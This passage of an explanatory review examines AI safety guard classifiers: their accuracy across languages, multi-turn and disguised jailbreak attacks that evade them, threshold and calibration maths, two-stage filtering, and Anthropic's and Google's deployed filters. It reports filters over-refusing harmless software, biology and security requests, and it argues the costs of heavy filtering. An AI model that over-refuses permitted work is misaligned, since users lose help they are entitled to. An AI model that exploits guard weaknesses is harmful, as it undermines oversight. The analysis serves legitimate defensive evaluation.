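| Hindi | 72.8% | 85.0% |

Across the seven languages, Llama Guard 3 averages 79.3% and X-Guard 77.8%, so neither approach is clearly better. Even the larger guard scores 13 points lower on average outside English. X-Guard was more accurate on prompts that mix several languages (83% compared with 62%), but that test had only 100 prompts.

These figures are useful for comparing languages, because every language has the same 500 responses, but less useful for predicting performance on real messages. Google's translation service produced the test texts, and the researchers point out that such texts lack native slang and harms specific to a culture. A Nepali insult with no English equivalent, for example, can't appear in this test. Language models labelled the English originals, so any labelling mistake carries over into all 132 languages.

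### Long conversations

A user can spread a harmful request over many messages that each look harmless. A guard trained on single prompts may not connect them. Kim tested three guards on either whole conversations or short lists of the user's messages, and found that performance on such text can be unstable.

Llama Guard 3, trained on the lists, caught 98% of the attacks in a small test of 195 long conversations and flagged only 1% of the harmless conversations when it used the best list formats. With the same formats, it caught only about 24% of the 2,037 multi-turn attacks in SafeDialBench. The two collections use different kinds of attack, and a developer who ran only the first test would not have discovered the low recall on the second.

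Nvidia's guard caught 99.0% of the SafeDialBench attacks when it read whole conversations and 87.8% with its best list format. Chance in training also had a large effect, with recall for another format ranging from 42.6% to 90.1% across three seeds. Training on three formats at once lowered Qwen3Guard's recall with its best format from 93.8% to 31.4%.

Qwen3Guard's large gain from the lists is also doubtful. The baseline version, which read whole conversations, scored exactly 54.9% with all three seeds. Separate training runs rarely agree that closely, so the training may have had no effect. The lists also omit the assistant's replies, which can show that the assistant has begun to comply.

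### Can further training damage a guard?

A company may want to adapt an existing guard to its own field, but Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* that even harmless training data can destroy a guard's ability to separate harmful from harmless text. They trained three guards on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, using QLoRA at rank 8 for three passes.

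To measure the separation, they compared the guard's internal states for harmful and harmless prompts:

S = ‖μₕ − μ_b‖ / (σₕ + σ_b).

Here μₕ and μ_b are the average states for harmful and harmless prompts, and σₕ and σ_b measure the spread within each group. A score near zero means that the two groups overlap almost completely. The team also gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for words of refusal:

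| Guard | Refusals before | Refusals after | Separation before | Separation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0, 2 billion weights | 85% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 5% | 15% | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 35% | 5% | 0.97 | 1.01 |

The results are a reason for caution, but they don't measure the loss of classification accuracy. The team used a keyword search to count refusals, although a guard is supposed to write a label, not refuse. The search found a refusal from the original Llama Guard 3 on only one of the 20 prompts, but in Choi and colleagues' tests the same guard had an F1 of 98.9 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Llama Guard 3's refusals rose after the training that supposedly damaged it, while WildGuard's separation score improved slightly.

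Granite Guardian's collapse also looks suspicious, because the distance between the two groups and the similarity between the old and new internal states are both exactly 0.00. All the published figures are consistent with the model's internal states having become zero for every prompt. A numerical fault could cause this, and it seems at least as likely as forgetting, since training lasted fewer than 200 steps at a low learning rate.

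The choice of training data matters too. Alpaca teaches a model to carry out instructions, whereas a hospital adapting a guard would normally use labelled medical conversations. *UniGuard* (2026) further trained the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion weights, on guard tasks. The original model's F1 was only 9.8 and 4.3 on two unfamiliar kinds of test. After training for such settings, the guard largely kept its original performance on prompts and responses. Further training therefore doesn't have to cause forgetting, but a developer should repeat the original safety tests afterwards.

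Hossain and colleagues also propose a remedy, which adds a penalty during training when the guard's internal states for 80 reference prompts move along the directions that best separate harmful from harmless text. With this penalty, Granite Guardian kept a separation score of 0.55 and refused 75% of the harmful prompts. The separation score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team measured it on the same reference prompts. For WildGuard, the team also measured how often harmful requests from four public collections succeeded, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The rate was 9.2% originally, 17.1% after ordinary training and 3.6% after training with the penalty.

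### Which remedies help?

More varied training data has the clearest measured benefit. When Choi and colleagues removed the human-written prompts from ExpGuard's general training data, F1 on public benchmarks fell from 85.7 to 81.3 for prompts and from 78.5 to 73.9 for responses. Removing the logged chats instead lowered the prompt score to 84.1. Neither change hurt specialist performance much, and removing the specialist data hardly affected the public benchmarks, so each kind of data mainly helped with similar text. Part of the effect of the human-written prompts may be due to quantity, since they made up about half of the training set, and some of them came from Aegis 2.0, which is also one of the benchmarks.

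Adding disguised requests to the training data can also help. After Choi and colleagues retrained ExpGuard with 270 extra specialist jailbreaks, it detected more of the disguised specialist prompts than any other guard they tested. Before that, it was only marginally better than WildGuard. But they made the extra examples with one of the four methods used in the test, so part of the test resembled the training data. Some of the other guards flagged more prompts after disguise than before. They were probably responding to the odd form of the text rather than the harmful request, and a guard that does this will also flag harmless text in the same form.

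Training the Ettin decoder on verdicts followed by reasons, rather than verdicts alone, helped far more on other datasets than on Aegis. In Alderete and colleagues' LoRA runs, adding the reasons raised balanced accuracy by 4 points on Aegis and 13 on WildJailbreak. It also cut false alarms on OR-Bench from 66% to 29% (95% interval for the reduction: 24 to 50 points), while the guard caught more toxic prompts. Training with reasons written for other prompts still reduced false alarms to between 41% and 44%, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on the reason matching the prompt. As on Aegis, part of the improvement may come from comparison with a decoder trained without reasons at a poorly tuned learning rate.

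Reasoning before the verdict may also help. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) presents a guard that came first in five of six out-of-distribution comparisons with guards trained on the same data. On Aegis 2.0 itself, it came second, 0.3 points behind the best guard. These results fit the idea that explanations help more on unfamiliar text. Na's experiment used mostly familiar kinds of text, so it was unlikely to detect such a benefit.

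A developer can also combine a small guard with a larger model. Alderete and colleagues call the two complementary but didn't test a combination. Their OR-Bench results do allow an estimate of how well one could perform. One such system would check every prompt with the fully fine-tuned encoder, pass only the flagged prompts to the 8B, and block those that the 8B also classifies as unsafe. False alarms would fall from the encoder's 27.1% to at most the 8B's 2.6%. The encoder flags 92.7% of the toxic prompts and the 8B flags 94.7%, so the system would block between 87.4% and 92.7% of them, depending on how much the two models' misses overlap.

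The 8B model would run on only about a quarter of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, and probably on a smaller share of ordinary traffic. This arrangement suits an operator whose main problem is false alarms. It would catch none of the disguised requests that the encoder misses on WildJailbreak unless the 8B model also checked some of the prompts that the encoder labels safe.

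## How is the blocking threshold set, and what do false alarms cost?

The best threshold for flagging a message depends on how common harmful messages are and on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

### From a score to a decision

Suppose a message has a probability p of being harmful. Let M be the cost of missing a harmful message and A the cost of a false alarm. Letting the message through has an expected cost of pM, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p)A. Flagging is cheaper when

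p > A / (A + M).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold should be 0.5. If a miss is 19 times as harmful, it should be 0.05. Zaratiana and colleagues keep the threshold for GLiGuard's harm categories at 0.5 on every benchmark. This makes the test fair because they can't tune the threshold to each dataset, but an operator for whom one mistake is worse than the other shouldn't copy it.

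Few operators can put a price on either mistake. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, express their preference as weights on error rates instead. Their classifiers look for requests for help with cyberattacks to Gemini, Google's assistant. On validation data, they choose the threshold that minimises

50 × (false-positive rate on ordinary prompts) + 5 × (share of attacks missed).

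The false-alarm rate is a share of harmless messages and the miss rate is a share of attacks, so giving the first ten times the weight doesn't make one false alarm count ten times as much as one miss. If 0.5% of messages are attacks, there are 199 harmless messages for each attack, so one percentage point of false alarms means 199 times as many mistakes as one percentage point of misses. Because ten times the weight is spread over 199 times as many mistakes, one miss counts about 20 times as much as one false alarm. If attacks are rarer, a miss counts for even more.

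### Rare harm and precision

Many safety benchmarks are roughly half harmful, which makes precision look much better than it will be in use. If π is the share of harmful messages, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F].

A guard with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has 95% precision and an F1 of 0.92 on a test set where half the messages are harmful. If only 0.5% of messages are harmful, the same guard has 8% precision and an F1 of 0.15.

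Operators therefore need to know how much recall a guard keeps at a low false-positive rate. Na measured this at a rate of 1% and found a recall of 44.8% for LeanGuard, the small encoder, and 10.1% for GuardReasoner-1B, which writes out its reasoning first. Their average F1 scores differ by only about one point. The table applies these figures to one million messages, assuming that 0.5% are harmful:

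| | LeanGuard | GuardReasoner-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught, out of 5,000 | 2,240 | 505 |
| False alarms, out of 995,000 harmless messages | 9,950 | 9,950 |
| Precision | 18% | 5% |
| False alarms for each harmful message caught | 4.4 | 19.7 |

If a reviewer spends one minute on each flag, finding one harmful message takes about five minutes with LeanGuard and 21 minutes with GuardReasoner.

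The comparison between the guards is more reliable than the absolute numbers. Safety benchmarks include many harmless prompts that look dangerous, so the same thresholds would probably flag fewer than 1% of ordinary harmless messages. Wrong labels also lower measured recall much more when the false-positive limit is strict. For example, a perfect guard would score every truly harmful item above every harmless one. If 2% of the test items labelled harmless are really harmful, a 1% limit allows only half of those mislabelled items to score above the threshold. If they are spread evenly among the other harmful items, the guard's measured recall is only about 50%. Wrong labels may therefore lower both guards' recall, but they can't easily explain a fourfold difference between them.

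An operator can set the false-positive rate on real traffic without labelling much of it. Almost all messages are harmless, so the share that a guard flags in a random sample is a rough upper estimate of its false-positive rate. To get a rate of about 0.1%, the operator chooses the threshold that flags the highest-scoring 0.1% of the sample. The sample has to be large. A guard with a true flag rate of 0.1% will flag about 100 messages in a sample of 100,000, give or take 20, but about five in a sample of 5,000, give or take four.

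Recall is much harder to measure on real traffic. In the example above, only 0.28% of the messages that LeanGuard lets through are harmful, so a reviewer would have to read about 360 of them, on average, to find one miss.

### Calibration

A guard is calibrated if its scores match how often messages are harmful. For example, 80% of the messages it scores at 0.8 should be harmful. The cost rule above works only with calibrated scores.

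A guard can be well calibrated on its training data and badly calibrated in use, because harmful messages are much rarer in real traffic. If half of the training data is harmful and the two kinds of message otherwise look the same in use, the odds change as follows:

odds in traffic = [score / (1 − score)] × [π / (1 − π)].

A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 that a message is harmful in the training data. If 0.5% of traffic is harmful, the same score corresponds to odds of 0.045 to 1, or a probability of about 4%. The score must exceed 0.995 for a message to be more likely harmful than harmless.

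An operator can correct this by rescaling the scores. Rescaling keeps the messages in the same order, so it doesn't change recall at a fixed false-positive rate. Na points out that the gap between LeanGuard and GuardReasoner therefore comes from how they rank messages, and better calibration wouldn't close it.

### Why do a reasoning guard's scores bunch near 0 and 1?

A strict threshold works well only if the guard can still separate harmful from harmless messages among its highest scores. Reasoning guards are often bad at this because their score is the probability of the verdict word after the written reasoning. Once the reasoning concludes that the user wants help with a crime, the probability of "unsafe" is close to 1, even if that conclusion is wrong.

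Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, tested how this affects recall. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the GuardReasoner dataset and ran it on nine safety tests, with and without reasoning before the verdict. They also tested existing models without further training, including QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. In each case, they compared the probabilities of the words "Safe" and "Unsafe". These are the average recall figures at a false-positive rate of 1%:

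| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 30.6% | 16.8% |

At the usual threshold of 0.5, the fine-tuned guard with reasoning caught 76.9% of harmful items but also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. At a threshold that limited false alarms to 5% of harmless items, it caught only 46.0% of harmful ones.

This is better evidence about reasoning than Na's comparison, in which the two guards also differ in size, architecture and pretraining. But the studies aren't fully independent, because both used the GuardReasoner training data and all nine of Chegini and colleagues' safety tests are among Na's thirteen.

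When the fine-tuned guard reasoned before giving a verdict, most of its scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when the verdict was wrong. When it didn't reason, many wrong verdicts had scores between 0.3 and 0.7, where a strict threshold can exclude them. Chegini and colleagues also measured how the score changed by stopping the reasoning after each token. For one harmless input, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%. The average also rose across all false alarms, but this is weaker evidence that reasoning causes overconfidence. The average includes only harmless inputs that ended with a high score, so many of them probably started lower.

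Reasoning usually raised overall accuracy in these experiments, whereas Na found no gain in F1. An operator who can accept many false alarms may therefore still benefit from reasoning. It can also help at a strict threshold. In a separate task, the models checked whether the supplied documents supported an answer. On questions about Covid, QwQ's recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging the model's scores from runs with and without reasoning raised recall to 79.2%, but requires running the model twice.

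Two other methods worked less well. Telling QwQ to answer "unsafe" only when it was at least 90% certain raised its recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%, but QwQ generally still did better without reasoning. Asking it to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 gave an average recall of 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without. The numbers were too coarse to set a precise threshold, and recall fell to zero on several datasets.

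### What happens to a flagged message?

The cost of a false alarm depends on what the application does next:

| Action | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| Block the message | The user gets no answer |
| Warn the user | The user has to read a notice before continuing |
| Send it to a stronger checker | Extra computation and delay |
| Pass it to another model | The user may get a worse answer |
| Log it for review | Staff time, and a stranger reads a private message |

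An operator can use a different threshold for each action. For example, a company might log messages that score above 0.6, send those above 0.8 to a stronger checker, and block only those that the checker confirms. Zaratiana and colleagues suggest routing messages by harm category as well. A self-harm flag could then lead to a helpline message, and a malware flag to a block.

Anthropic may pass a message flagged on Fable 5 to another model. OpenAI sometimes runs its Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so the user doesn't have to wait but may see harmful text before the check finishes. OpenAI can still intervene if it finds unsafe content.

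The operator also has to decide whether to tell the user about the flag. Anthropic originally hid Fable 5's safeguards for requests related to developing frontier language models, according to an announcement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. Anthropic explained that people can probe visible safeguards for weaknesses, so these take longer to make robust, whereas invisible ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. It later called hiding them "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would visibly switch to Opus 4.8. Hiding a flag makes each false alarm more harmful, because a user who doesn't know about the flag may rely on a worse answer or waste time rewriting a good prompt.

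### Two-stage filtering

When a cheap guard screens messages for an expensive one, let c₁ and c₂ be their costs per message and e the share of traffic that the cheap guard passes on. The average cost is

c₁ + e·c₂.

Suppose the first guard flags 98% of the 5,000 harmful messages in the earlier example and 5% of the harmless ones. It then sends 4,900 harmful and 49,750 harmless messages to the second guard, about 5.5% of the traffic. If the second guard flags 90% of these harmful messages and 2% of the harmless ones, the system catches 4,410 harmful messages and raises 995 false alarms, a precision of 82%.

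The two stages together would cost about $280 per million texts at Jeon and colleagues' prices, which are $25 for a small encoder and $4,700 for Llama Guard 4. The saving would be smaller on hardware that suits the large guard better.

The second guard's false-positive rate may be higher than 2%, because the harmless messages it receives are ones the first guard has already wrongly flagged. If it also flags 20% of them, the system raises 9,950 false alarms and its precision falls to 31%. The operator should therefore test the second guard on messages the first one flags, since its error rate on ordinary messages may be much lower.

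Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal state the assistant has already computed, so running it takes almost no extra compute. The system accepts messages with a low probe score, flags those with a high score, and sends only those in between to a language model. A probe backed by Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. Sending about 8% of messages to Flash lowered the error further, although the error bars are wide and overlap.

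### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on filters in use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters trained on synthetic data to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules that define which content is permitted, such as explanations of school chemistry, and which is restricted, such as help with acquiring controlled chemicals.

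A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. The team varies them through translation, paraphrasing and known jailbreak methods, then adds a pool of ordinary harmless texts. The team fine-tunes Claude models on this data to produce two classifiers. One checks the prompt, and the other scores the response as the assistant writes it and can stop the response partway through.

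The first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable. For a later version, the team wrote many more permitted categories, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller model. This version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and raised the cost of running the assistant by 23.7%.

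Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false alarms. For example, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on multi-turn WildChat conversations. The limit was five percentage points on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts are meant to look harmful.

The 0.38-point figure applies only to a filter for chemical weapons. When the team used the improved method with the prototype's broader constitution, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%. The number of subjects a filter covers can therefore matter as much as its accuracy on each one.

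Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the system much cheaper. They first replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the response together with the prompt, then added a smaller classifier as a first stage, and finally used a probe for that stage. Costs in the table are relative to the older type of system:

| System | Computing cost | Share of traffic refused |
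|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The formula explains the last drop in compute well. In the third system, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the larger one and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the larger classifier's compute. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, so the average falls to about 0.055, an eightfold reduction. The earlier drop from 150 to 27.8 came partly from updating the larger classifier, which alone cut its compute to a third.

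The paper compares its final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the earlier paper. A fairer comparison is in the table, where the older type of system refused 0.073% of traffic. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two before it.

The newer system may resist attacks better than the older one, but the evidence is limited. Paid testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the newer system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older one. Because they found only one weakness in the newer system, the 95% interval for its rate extends above the older system's rate.

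### Which figures are independent?

Outsiders can test a guard on public benchmarks, but only the company that runs an assistant can measure how often its filters block real messages. The Claude.ai figures all come from Anthropic. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also tested versions of its system, but only for resistance to attack, not for how many harmless messages it blocks.

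Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05%, or 500 flags per million messages, on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in a trial the company ran alongside the live service. They don't report how many of these flags were false alarms, but most could be, because requests for help with weapons of mass destruction are probably very rare.

Google's figures come from test datasets, including some past user traffic. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini, but they don't give a flag rate for the live service. OpenAI reports how much computation its safety reasoning uses, but not a flag rate.

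*Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5*, an article on the news site it-daily, reports complaints from users on Reddit and elsewhere that the filters blocked many software development tasks. People with a problem are more likely to post about it, so these complaints can't show how common the problem is. But they are consistent with Anthropic's Fable 5 fallback billing guide, in which the company calls the safeguards "deliberately conservative" and says that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them.

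### The case against heavy filtering

A low average false-positive rate can hide a high rate for people who work on sensitive subjects. Suppose 2% of harmless messages come from nurses, lawyers and teachers asking about overdoses, violent crimes or extremism, and a guard flags 20% of those messages. If it flags 0.6% of all other harmless messages, the overall false-positive rate is about 1%, but these professionals receive about 40% of the false alarms.

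Google's tests show how large such differences can be. Its researchers compared ordinary coding prompts with harmless security questions, such as a request to explain a past data breach:

| Classifier | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attack prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% |
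| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% |

Flash flags the security questions almost 50 times as often as ordinary prompts. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that their classifiers caused more false alarms on chemistry questions than on general traffic. People who defend computer systems or teach chemistry may be among the most affected.

Errors can also affect some social groups more than others. A guard that treats the phrase "black women" as hateful, as Markov and colleagues' early classifier did, would block people for describing themselves. Guards are also often less accurate in languages other than English. An average false-positive rate doesn't show either problem, so operators need to measure the rate separately by subject, language and social group mentioned.

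False alarms also add up for frequent users. If errors are independent, someone who sends 100 harmless messages has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about a 5% chance at a rate of 0.05%. Even one blocked answer could be dangerous for a person asking what to do after an overdose.

Developers reply that some kinds of misuse are so harmful that many false alarms are worth accepting. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected this to frustrate legitimate users but accepted that because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a "safety margin", which means setting the classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic made this margin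 much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

The cost rule supports this reasoning up to a point. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile even when the chance of harm is one in 10,000. But the rule assumes that a block prevents the harm. If nine out of ten people with harmful intentions would get the same help elsewhere, a block prevents only a tenth of the expected harm, and the threshold should be about ten times higher. Developers can justify blocking almost anything by assuming a large enough disaster, so they should explain how the help they block would lead to one.

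Heavy filtering is easier to defend for questions about biological weapons than for ordinary medical or legal questions, where a missed harmful request usually does less damage and a refusal can itself cause harm. It is also easier to defend when wrongly flagged requests go to a weaker model instead of being refused.

Developers can start with strict filters and relax them later. OpenAI often applies stricter policies when it launches a model, then adjusts them as it learns more about the risks in use. For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic is trying to reduce false positives partly by considering "account trust signals". These signals can help because the same question is less likely to be harmful if it comes from a verified hospital account than from an account with a history of abuse. But a student or new user may have no record of trustworthy use, so they could continue to face blocks that an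 established institution avoids.
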